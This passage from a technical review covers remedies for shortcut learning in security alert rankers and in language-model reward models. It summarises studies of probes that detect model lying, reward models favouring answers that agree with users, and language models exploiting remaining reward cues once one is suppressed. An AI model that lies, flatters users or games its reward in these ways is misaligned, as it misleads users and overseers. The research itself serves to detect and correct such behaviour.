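| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
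| Their own, including orders to give wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Results for the probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt barely changed when both answers had the same character prompt, which suggests that it didn't rely on that prompt. But it almost always ranked the wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one broke the format. A probe can therefore pass a test for one cue while depending heavily on another. The researchers' own probe did well on all the tests, though they had designed its training data to break the same correlations. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and on similar tests for how likely an answer was and whether it matched a character's belief. But its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers had the same character prompt, so it probably relies on at least one more cue that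 these tests don't cover.

The two studies also disagree about what a detector should flag. When a model playing a medieval farmer states a false belief, Gupta and colleagues count it as honest role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false belief as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, and they argue that false content can harm users whatever the reason for it. A probe that flags such an answer is therefore wrong under the first definition but correct under the second.

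### Problems with edited records

An edit can produce a record unlike any the model would receive in use. Filling the empty reasoning fields in ALFAgent with the generic sentence repeats that sentence about 21 times in an average run. Placing a truthful sentence after a flat-earther prompt creates text the model would rarely write itself. A model may do worse on such inputs because they are unusual, so researchers need to give the same edited inputs to a comparison model, and preferably also test an edit of similar size that doesn't change the cue.

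A result of no change can also be misleading. In Xu and Gao's test, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 points (95% interval −2.2 to +4.9) when the reasoning at the faulty step was paraphrased. But the classifier, without retraining, still found the error in 273 of the 285 paraphrased runs, so most of the cue had survived. The paraphrases also preserved the claims, so the test can't show whether the judges relied on them.

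Event logs make some edits simpler because a program can delete an event exactly, but redundant events are harder to handle. Suppose every burst of failed logins also triggers an account lockout, and a ridge penalty divides the weight of 4.39 equally between them. Deleting only the failed logins lowers the score by about 2.2, half of the combined effect. The score from a tree-based ranker that checks for either event might not change. Deleting both events measures the full effect and avoids leaving a lockout with no failed logins before it, which never happens in practice.

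Adding the event raises the same issue of consistency, but it shows more directly how much the ranking depends on the event. If the developer adds a burst to a harmless case with neither event, the learned ranker moves that case above all 485 cases with only the connection, including 80 incidents. Adding an equally long burst of successful logins instead would help control for the amount of added text or the number of events. The size of the change shows how vulnerable the queue is to such a case, but only real data can show how often one occurs.

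## Trials of general remedies for shortcut learning

Once edits to the record show that a ranker relies on a burst of failed logins, its developers can try to train it to stop relying on them. Researchers designed most general remedies for image or text classifiers, so nearly all the trials measure accuracy rather than the order of a queue. Some remedies require developers to know only which feature is spurious, others require a list of the training items that contain it, and a few try to do without either.

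Many general remedies for shortcut learning divide the training data into groups by label and by whether the spurious feature is present. The security queue has four groups: 900 incidents with a burst, 100 incidents without one, 900 harmless cases with a burst and 8,100 harmless cases without one.

### Removing or rebalancing a known event type

Developers can delete the burst from every record and retrain. In the queue, this leaves only the new outbound connection and gives an AUC of 0.875. Deletion fails when another event carries the same information. If every burst also triggers an account lockout, the retrained ranker gives the lockout the burst's weight of 4.39, and the ranking stays the same.

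Rebalancing keeps the burst in the record but breaks its link with the label. Developers weight the cases so that all four groups count equally. An incident without a burst counts nine times as much as an incident with one, and a harmless case with a burst counts nine times as much as one without. After this weighting, the burst occurs in half of each class. The pairs that raise the ranker's weight on the burst balance the pairs that lower it, so that weight goes to ln 1 = 0. The connection's link with the label doesn't change, so the ranker's weight on it stays at 4.33. Rebalancing also removes the lockout's link with the label, because the lockout becomes equally common in both classes.

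The table compares the rankers under the training conditions and after a shift in which half the cases in each class have a burst.

| Training | AUC before shift | AUC after shift | Incidents in first 1,500, before | Incidents in first 1,500, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.9675 | 0.6875 | 848 | 420 |
| Full rebalancing | 0.875 | 0.875 | 806 | 806 |
| Partial rebalancing | 0.967 | 0.875 | 843 | 806 |

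Full rebalancing lowers AUC by 0.0925 if the shift does not occur and raises it by 0.1875 if it does, so by AUC it is worthwhile if the chance of the shift exceeds 33%. But if analysts read only the first 1,500 cases, rebalancing misses 42 more incidents without the shift and catches 386 more with it, so a chance of about 10% is enough. A team has less reason to rebalance in advance if it monitors the frequency of bursts and can retrain within a day, and more reason if its attackers can avoid failed logins at will.

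Partial rebalancing avoids most of the trade-off. If the weighted data have bursts in 75% of incidents and 25% of harmless cases, the burst's weight is ln 9 = 2.20. This is well below the connection's weight, so the burst only breaks ties, and it does harm only if bursts become more common in harmless cases than in incidents. But this result depends on having one strong core feature, because even a small weight on the burst would outweigh some of the core features if they were many and weak.

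Unequal weights also make training noisier. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each case's weight. Under full rebalancing, the 1,000 incidents are worth about 360 equally weighted ones, and the 9,000 harmless cases about 3,240.

The method also does not protect against choosing the wrong event. If developers rebalanced the connection, the resulting ranker would use only the burst. Its AUC would be 0.90 on the training distribution, higher than the connection-only ranker's, but would fall to 0.50 after the shift.

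### Counterfactual examples

Instead of weighting existing cases, developers can add a copy of each case with the same label, removing the burst if it is present and adding it if it is absent. The burst then occurs in exactly half of each class, and no case has nine times the influence of another. A program can make these copies from a structured log, with the same precautions about related events as for any edited record. Developers must know that the burst doesn't affect the outcome, because if it does, some copies will have the wrong label.

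Editing images to expose shortcuts requires a generative model and someone to check the edits. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe one such method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender and other colleagues introduced in 2023. CFKD changes an image just enough to make a biased classifier change its prediction. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the classifier responded to something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

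CFKD needs no group labels and can work even if the training data contain no bias-conflicting items, but it requires a teacher who can reliably classify unusual items. For security alerts, the teacher would be an analyst who can tell whether an edited case is still an incident.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which lets a model do badly on a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead looks for the parameters θ that solve

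min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa and colleagues developed the best-known version in 2020. Their algorithm gives each group a weight, increases the weights of groups with high losses, and trains on the weighted sum. It can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that developers tune. With 8 items in one group and 392 in another, the smaller group gets an addition seven times as large.

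Group DRO requires a group label for every training item and a model that can't simply memorise the small groups. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models with very many parameters may memorise the items without the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. Before any correction, for example, Delzer and Bender's classifiers had perfect training accuracy in every group in seven of nine cases, but accuracy in the worst test group ranged from 1% to 42%. When the training loss is close to zero in every group, changing the groups' weights has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong penalties on large parameter values and stopped training early.

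Wrong labels are another difficulty. False incidents can make up almost half of the recorded incidents without a burst, as in the earlier example of label noise. If a method concentrates on the group with the highest loss, much of its training will go to fitting these false incidents.

The small group may also change after training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this with photographs of faces, where nobody in the minority group wears glasses during training and everybody does during testing. In a security queue, all 100 incidents without a burst could come from one attacker. If those incidents were given more weight, the ranker would learn that attacker's habits.

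### Upweighting the first model's errors

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, does not need group labels for the training data. Developers train one model, give more weight to the items it misclassifies, and train again. The method assumes that these errors are mostly bias-conflicting items. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that JTT still requires group labels for a small validation set, which developers use to choose settings such as the extra weight.

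The assumption fails in the security queue. A logistic regression gives a probability above 50% only to cases with both events, so it misclassifies 280 incidents and 45 harmless cases. Only 145 of these 325 errors are bias-conflicting. The other 180 are incidents that have the burst but lack the connection, and counting them more heavily strengthens the shortcut. If each error counts ten times in the second round, the burst gets a weight of 2.80 and the connection 2.11, so harmless cases with only the burst still rank above incidents with only the connection.

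JTT is more suitable when the core feature is nearly always reliable, because a model then makes most of its errors on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. In the queue, a fifth of the incidents lack the connection.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR; Kirichenko et al., 2023) is based on the idea that a biased network may have learned the core features but given them too little weight in its last layer. Developers retrain only that layer, using data with equal numbers of items from each group, ideally items the network hasn't seen before.

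The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. In the queue, taking 100 cases from each group would keep only 400 of 10,000 cases. Balancing two event types at once would split the data into eight groups, some of them tiny. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* makes the same objection and adds that a few items can't represent the variety within a group.

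A linear ranker has no earlier layers, so DFR amounts to rebalancing the data by discarding some of it. With a neural ranker, DFR can work only if the frozen layers have learned the core signal. They may not have, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's network, where an easy cue kept the signal from developing.

### Invariance across environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals or months. It looks for features whose relationship with the label is the same in all of them. A practical version minimises

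Σ_e R_e(f) + λ Σ_e [d/da R_e(a·f) at a = 1]²,

where R_e(f) is the loss of the scoring function f in environment e. The second sum is zero if multiplying the scores by a slightly larger or smaller number wouldn't reduce the loss in any environment.

Suppose a backup program raised the share of harmless cases with a burst from 10% to 50%, and the security team has data from before and after the change. The best weight for the burst falls from ln 81 = 4.39 to ln 9 = 2.20, while the best weight for the connection stays at 4.33. A score that uses only the connection, with a weight of 4.33, meets the condition in both periods, while the ordinary ranker's score meets it only in the first.

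Developers can use IRM without naming the burst, but they need environments in which the burst's link with the label differs. If bursts are equally common among harmless cases in every month of data, the burst looks like as stable a predictor as the connection.

### Penalties that know which feature is spurious

A developer who can name the spurious feature can penalise the model for using it. For a linear ranker, the penalty is λw_b², added to the loss, where w_b is the weight on the burst feature. A neural network has no single weight for the feature, so RR-ClArC first finds the direction in the network's activations that separates items with the feature from items without it. It then penalises the squared change in the output as the activations move along that direction. A related method, P-ClArC, removes the direction from the activations instead.

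General penalties treat all the uncertain features alike. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, compared three of these with one that uses causal information. Besides ridge, the three include lasso, which adds up the weights' absolute values instead of their squares, and EYE, which combines the two to favour features that experts know to be causal. The fourth, causal-effect regularisation, is a weighted ridge penalty:

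Σᵢ βᵢ² / τᵢ,

where βᵢ is the weight of feature i and τᵢ is its estimated causal effect. A feature with almost no estimated effect gets a very heavy penalty.

In their synthetic data, two known causes, two unknown causes and random noise determined the outcome. A fifth feature, the shortcut, was correlated with some of these variables in training but was random in testing. When the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes, all four penalties nearly eliminated its influence on a linear model. When it was also correlated with the unknown causes, or was a noisy copy of the outcome, only causal-effect regularisation worked. When the shortcut was correlated with both kinds of cause, lasso put all the uncertain weight on it, because this one feature could replace two genuine causes.

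Hong and colleagues in effect specified which feature was spurious when they set up the successful method. They set the shortcut's causal effect at 0.001 and every other feature's at 1, which made the penalty on the shortcut 1,000 times as heavy as the penalty on any other feature. The result shows that an accurate estimate of causal effects helps, but it does not show that developers can obtain one.

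The earlier example of two standardised features with a correlation of 0.8 shows how much the weights depend on this estimate. Only the first feature affects the outcome, but the ordinary ridge penalty raised the second feature's weight from 0 to 0.14. Making the penalty on the second feature 1,000 times as heavy gives weights of 0.91 and 0.001. If the developer mistakenly puts the heavy penalty on the first feature, the weights become 0.004 and 0.72.

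This example also contradicts a theoretical result by Hong and colleagues that ridge regression never increases the size of the shortcut's weight. Their proof shows that certain combinations of the weights shrink, which doesn't imply that each weight shrinks. In their experiments, ridge spread weight over the unknown causes and the shortcut.

Their results on other data were mixed. One task was to sort handwritten digits into low and high, with colours that matched the label in training and contradicted it in testing. Increasing the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the test AUC by nearly 0.9. The gain could be this large only because a model that relies on the colours ranks nearly every test pair the wrong way round. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, penalties above 0.01 reduced the influence of negation words but also made the predictions worse. In a small neural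 network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes.

### A trial with eight bias-conflicting images per group

Delzer and Bender compared five remedies under deliberately difficult conditions. They used five image collections, ranging from synthetic squares to tissue samples from two hospitals, and made two versions of four of them. Each of these eight versions had 800 training and 200 validation images. A minority group made up 1% of the images, 8 for training and 2 for validation. The fifth collection contained 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, where size was a natural but misleading cue to maturity.

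All the remedies started from the same biased classifiers. The trial reported average group accuracy (the mean of the four groups' accuracies) and worst-group accuracy (the lowest of the four). The first two columns of figures below are averages over all nine versions, calculated from the published results. Every method except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average group accuracy, follicles |
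|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine versions. However, its teacher in this trial was another classifier, which Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data for the same task. The other methods had no such teacher. In practice, an expert would have to judge four edited images for each original, or about 4,000 for a set of 1,000. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors, so the result needs independent confirmation. On one version of the tissue samples, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

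The trial's design put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on a balanced set of images already used to train the classifier. In most versions this set had only 32 images, and the classifier got all or nearly all of them right, so there was little left to correct. In the follicle version the set had 372 images, and the classifier got 81.6% of them right. DFR raised average group accuracy by 10.2 points in that version, compared with an average of 3.4 points in the other eight.

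They then repeated the trial without true group labels. They used a tool called SpRAy to cluster the images by which features had influenced the classifier, and treated the clusters as labels. Even with manual adjustment, they got no usable labels for four of the nine versions. In one of the others, only 6 of the 30 images assigned to a minority group belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which was worse than no correction.

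Choosing among trained models was also unreliable, because two validation images are too few to measure accuracy on a group. A classifier that gets only 10% of a group right has a 1% chance of getting both images right. If developers try 100 settings that each produce such a classifier, and the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get both right. On the follicles, where the validation groups were larger, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6% on the test data, although a similar setting would have scored 81.1%. Group DRO and DFR have fewer settings to tune, which reduces this risk.

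### ShortcutProbe and the cost of missing labels

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, proposed a method that needs no group labels in training or validation. It looks for features shared by items that belong to different classes but receive the same prediction. The method represents these features as a small subspace of the network's internal representation and trains the subspace so that an item's projection onto it still produces the prediction. It then retrains the last layer to minimise

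λ × L_full / L_shortcut,

where L_full is the loss on the full representation and L_shortcut is the loss when the layer receives only the projection. The layer therefore has to predict well from the whole representation and badly from the suspected shortcut.

Five of their data sets had known groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy when all the correction methods used the same half of the validation data and had no group labels.

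| Data | Ordinary training | JTT | DFR | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 80.3% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 45.6% | 40.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 22.0% | 60.4% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| Contradiction between sentences | 67.0% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Toxic comments | 58.5% | 68.3% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

ShortcutProbe did best each time, though its lead on the bird photographs is smaller than the variation between training runs. Zheng and colleagues also tested it on animals photographed in unfamiliar contexts, where it reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for ordinary training, 77.6% for Group DRO and 74.3% for REx, a method related to IRM.

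ShortcutProbe still helped when its subspace was random, so some of its gains may come from the extra constraint on the last layer rather than from identifying shortcuts. The definition of a shortcut would also cause problems in the security queue. The 45 harmless cases that the logistic regression classifies as incidents have both the burst and the connection, so a method that looks for what they share with real incidents could remove the core feature too.

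DFR normally uses group labels, but Zheng and colleagues gave it only class labels so they could compare methods fairly without group labels. *SAGE* (2026) includes results with group labels for the same hair-colour task. DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% with group labels in the validation data, above ShortcutProbe's 83.4% without them. JTT reached 81.1% when developers could use validation group labels to choose its settings and 40.6% when they couldn't. The two papers' experiments aren't fully comparable, but the available labels can clearly reverse the order of the methods.

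Even methods that train without group labels often use them to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final model for every method by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. Zheng and colleagues instead used the lowest accuracy in any class, which requires no group labels but can hide a poor result for a small group within a class.

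Other methods estimate the missing labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes two. SSA learns to predict the spurious feature from a few items with group labels, while GIC uses a second data set in which the groups occur in different proportions. Developers can then pass the estimated groups to a method such as Group DRO. This step is often unnecessary for event logs because a program can read the event types directly, though developers still have to decide which types are spurious.

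The number of bias-conflicting items matters for every method that learns from existing data. Delzer and Bender note that earlier, successful trials of DFR and Group DRO had several hundred training items in each minority group. The smallest group in the security queue has 100 incidents, fewer than in those trials but more than in Delzer and Bender's own. The queue's developers could reasonably expect rebalancing to work with a few recorded event types, but should be more cautious with a large neural ranker.

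### Groups of pairs

Worst-group accuracy can improve without any change in a ranking. If developers give incidents and harmless cases equal total weight in the security queue, the predicted odds of an incident rise ninefold for every case, so the order of the queue stays the same. For cases with only the connection, the predicted probability of an incident rises from 16.5% to 64%. A classifier with a 50% threshold then finds 80% of the incidents without a burst, up from none, but it also flags all 900 harmless cases with a burst. Gains in the classifier trials may therefore come partly from a better threshold, which doesn't help a ranker.

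For a pairwise ranker, the groups should be the four kinds of pairs used in disaggregated evaluation. Group DRO minimises the highest average pairwise loss among these four groups. In the queue, all four losses are equal when the burst's weight is zero. A positive weight raises the loss on pairs where only the harmless case has the burst, and a negative weight raises it on pairs where only the incident does. The solution is therefore a weight of zero for the burst and 4.33 for the connection, as in full rebalancing.

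When cases are paired, their weights multiply. Full rebalancing gives a weight of nine to an incident without a burst and to a harmless case with one, so a pair of the two counts 81 times as much as a pair in which only the incident has a burst. This offsets the original 81-to-1 ratio between the two kinds of pair. Weighting pairs directly can correct that ratio without changing the weight of any other pair.

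Defining errors on pairs also fixes JTT in this example, because in most of the misordered pairs only the harmless case has the burst. If the second round counts each misordered pair 81 times, the burst's weight falls to zero and the connection keeps a weight of 2.13. But a developer would have to compare the cells first to know to use 81, so choosing the setting still requires information about the event type.

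When training uses small batches, a random batch of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no incident without a burst, and hence no pair in the cell that matters most. Developers can avoid this by sampling each batch from all four groups. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) points out that pairwise losses also differ in how strongly they correct severe mistakes. The correction from the logistic loss never exceeds a fixed maximum, however badly a pair is misordered, whereas the correction from a squared hinge loss keeps growing. A squared hinge loss would correct badly misordered pairs faster, but it would also respond more strongly to wrong labels.

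Several methods already apply robustness or fairness to pairs. *A Distributionally Robust Area Under Curve Maximization Model* (2020) defines its loss on pairs of items from opposite classes instead of on single items. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) trains rankers under constraints on the AUC within and between groups. One constraint requires the AUC to be the same for every combination of the positive's group and the negative's group. In the queue, the ranker that ignores the burst meets this constraint, with an AUC of 0.875 in both cells. The ranker that uses the burst only to break ties violates it, with AUCs of 0.99 and 0.76, even though it does at least as well as the first ranker before and after the shift. Strict equality can therefore rule out a harmless and useful cue.

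Developers may not need to retrain. *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (2020) keeps the order within each group and changes only how the two ordered lists merge. In the queue, subtracting one point from every case with a burst moves the connection-only cases above the burst-only ones, which gives the same order as partial rebalancing. This works because the burst adds a constant to the score. If the burst also changes how a neural ranker uses other events, the order within each group may be wrong, and merging the lists differently cannot correct it.

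These adjustments assume that the record correctly shows which cases contain the event, so parsing errors can put cases in the wrong group. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) notes that earlier methods for handling wrong group labels either don't generalise to pairwise ranking or aren't suitable for direct use there. A wrong event label, like a wrong outcome label, affects every pair that contains the case.

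## Trials of remedies in preference and click rankers

Researchers have tested remedies more often on reward models, which score a language model's answers, than on any other kind of learned ranker. Developers train them on pairs of answers and usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer A beats answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Choosing the scores that make the recorded preferences most likely amounts to minimising the pairwise logistic loss used for the security queue. A cue that preferred answers often share can therefore gain weight just as the burst of failed logins did.

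Developers use the ranker's scores to pick the best of several answers, to label new training pairs, or to train a language model to give higher-scoring answers. This training changes the model's answers in response to the ranker, whereas the cases in an alert queue do not change.

### Length, agreement and format

The best-documented cues are properties of style rather than event types: an answer's length, its agreement with the user's stated view, and formatting such as bold text. Style is often partly relevant, since a longer answer may be better because it is more complete, whereas the burst plays no part in any intrusion. Style is also harder to edit than a log, from which a program can simply delete the burst, because it is hard to halve an answer without changing what it tells the reader.

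In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard, for several biases, including biases towards length and agreement with the user. For school maths problems, they compared an incorrect answer with a short correct answer and with a padded version of the same correct answer. Padding should not change how often the correct answer wins. An older model based on DeBERTa, a text encoder, chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, while several newer models chose it less often. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently produced the opposite bias.

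All five models still favor answers that agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model had ranked correctly without a hint, the model scored the wrong answer highest 24% to 63% of the time. The models also give hedged answers lower scores. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

### Changing the training pairs

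Length balancing adjusts the training data so that the preferred answer is not usually the longer one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, collected results for this and other remedies from 30 published works. In one of them, by Singhal and colleagues, balancing changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT, a set of questions and answers. But the reward model's accuracy in predicting human preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

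Bu and colleagues found a smaller loss on the same data, 3.2 percentage points, but when they trained a language model with the balanced reward model, its average answer shrank from 198 tokens (words or parts of words) to 125. An automated judge preferred these answers to those of a normally trained model in 25% of comparisons and rejected them in 45%. Balancing more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, as did a method that splits the score into length and quality parts and discards the length part.

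Bu and colleagues' method keeps the length part and learns how much it should count for each prompt. The resulting language model won 37% of comparisons with the normally trained one and lost 28%, with somewhat shorter answers. This result comes from a single training run, but it fits the view that length matters for some requests and not others. A team that rebalances an event type could likewise lose useful information if the event is a real sign of the outcome in some cases, as failed logins might be for one kind of intrusion.

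Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, adds edited answers to the training pairs. A language model first lists the qualities that should decide the preference, and the edits follow that list, so developers don't have to name the spurious cues. Lamparth and colleagues report that a language model trained with Crome's scores won 59.9% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, compared with 52.4% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. When Crome instead picked the best of several answers, refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common. All these results come from one language model.

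Moya and colleagues, whose theory explains why more data of the same kind doesn't help, propose training on ties, meaning pairs of equally good answers. For a tie whose scores differ by d, the loss is

½ log(1 + exp(−d)) + ½ log(1 + exp(d)),

which is smallest when d is zero. In the security queue, a tie could consist of two harmless cases that match on the new outbound connection, only one of which has a burst. Adding 90,000 such ties, one for every hundred ordinary pairs, lowers the burst's weight from 4.39 to about 3.5 and the connection's from 4.33 to about 3.8. Incidents with only the connection then rank above harmless cases with only the burst. If the ties count as much in total as the nine million ordinary pairs, the burst's weight falls to about 0.4 and the connection's to about 4.1.

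Ties therefore work much like partial rebalancing and require the same knowledge. If the developer draws pairs of harmless cases at random, many pairs also differ in the connection, and training reduces both weights.

### Separating the cue inside the reward model

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced CausalRM in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. It splits the network's internal representation of an answer into two parts. The reward depends only on the first part, which they call causal. A second predictor is trained to predict the human preference from the other part, and the network learns to make that impossible. A third component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that the network can't discard information. A further penalty limits how much information each part holds.

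Their test with a planted cue is the closest of these trials to a salient event type. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. The phrase therefore appears only in the preferred answer in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4%, so a linear ranker would give it a weight of ln 16 = 2.77. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The table gives accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, and the difference from models trained without the planted phrase.

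| Reward model | Accuracy with planted cue | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| GoalRM, which learns to contrast good and bad answers | 62.2% | −8.9 points |
| InfoRM, which limits the information in the representation | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

If the phrase appeared independently in each test answer, 42% of pairs had it in exactly one answer. A model that always chose that answer, but kept the standard model's 70.6% accuracy on the rest, would be right in about 62% of all pairs. The standard model did slightly worse, so the planted phrase apparently also disrupted what it learned from the rest of the text.

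CausalRM's training objective doesn't fully explain why it lost so few points. The method strips the non-causal part of anything that predicts the preference, which in training includes the planted phrase, but this step doesn't keep the phrase out of the causal part. Limiting information may help, since InfoRM uses that technique alone and lost only 4.0 points. In the security queue, the burst predicts incidents about as well as the connection does, and no term in the objective distinguishes which of them belongs to the attack. A trial on event logs would be needed to show that the method works there.

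The gains on unaltered data were smaller. CausalRM predicted 72.3% of preferences between conversational answers, compared with 70.6% for the standard model. On data from other sources, it predicted 62.3%, compared with 59.7%. When Yang and colleagues trained language models to solve maths problems, the models trained with CausalRM got 74.0% of final answers right, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the standard reward model.

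Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead require developers to list the cues. Their method, PRISM, measures each cue in every answer, with a simple count or a language model acting as judge, and changes the loss for a pair to

−log σ(r_w − r_l − λ₁K) + λ₂R,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar cues and smaller when they differ. Training therefore demands a wider margin where the cues can't explain the preference. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each cue across a batch of answers.

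Ye and colleagues report that language models trained with PRISM are more accurate on unfamiliar preference data and rely less on shortcuts. But the correlation penalty could overcorrect in the security queue. The burst and the connection are correlated across the queue, so even the scores of a ranker that uses only the connection have a correlation of 0.43 with the burst. To bring that correlation to zero while keeping the connection's weight at 4.33, the ranker would have to subtract 1.58 points for a burst, which would lower its AUC from 0.875 to 0.78. Penalising the correlation separately among incidents and among harmless cases avoids this, because within each class the scores of a ranker that doesn't use the burst are uncorrelated with it.

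### Correcting a finished reward model

Some methods leave training alone and change the reward model's internal activations when it scores an answer. Fein and colleagues average the activations for answers with a cue and for answers without it, and take the difference between the two averages as the cue's direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then replace the activations h with

h − α(p·h)p,

where α sets the strength. At α = 1 this removes everything the activations contain along that direction.

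Lamparth and colleagues tested the length correction by having each of five reward models choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. On general prompts, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. In length-adjusted comparisons, four of the five corrected models chose better answers than their uncorrected versions. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but this gain came from the old DeBERTa model, whose accuracy rose by 3.6 points. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

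The best strength also differed between models. In another test, Fein and colleagues paired each answer with the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high", then measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the answer was correct. Removing the full direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which did best at half strength. A developer therefore needs some answers already known to be right or wrong to set α.

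The correction failed for agreement with the user. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks, probably because the model's signal for agreement overlaps with its signal for correctness. A neural ranker that reads raw logs could have the same problem with an event that usually accompanies real evidence. If the ranker takes event types as separate inputs, the developer can change the event's weight directly.

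In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) find the individual neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with five cues (length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text) and fix each one at its median value. Those neurons then pass the same values to the rest of the network for every answer.

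They compared this with a fixed penalty per character and with a regression that subtracts the score expected for an answer of a given length. In the benchmark's easy pairs, the better answer also has the more elaborate style. The hard pairs are the bias-conflicting ones, because the more elaborate style belongs to the worse answer.

| Reward model and correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
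| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| with length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| with length regression | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| with fixed neurons | 86.2% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX (7 billion parameters) | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| with length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| with length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| with fixed neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% |

The neuron method avoids the trade-off mainly because it changes little. In FsfairX it fixed fewer than one neuron in a thousand, and the results hardly changed. Length regression reversed the bias in the same model, making it much better at hard pairs than at easy ones. Averaging the results for easy and hard pairs would hide this reversal, just as overall AUC can hide opposite errors in two cells.

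Fixing neurons looked better when Shinoda and colleagues used the corrected scores to label training pairs for other language models. With GRM as the labeller, fixing neurons raised Llama 3 8B's win rate against a reference model from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. After the win rates were adjusted for length, however, the penalty did better, with 44.5% compared with 41.9% for fixing neurons. Which method seems better depends on whether the evaluation rewards length.

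### When suppressing one cue strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that when one cue is removed from a reward model, training pushes the language model towards exploiting another cue that still raises the score. They call this effect reward bias substitution.

In one trial, researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to maximise the score from a leading reward model minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They tested three values of λ, each with four random seeds. They then measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions and free-response trivia questions, and the confidence it stated in its trivia answers.

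| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
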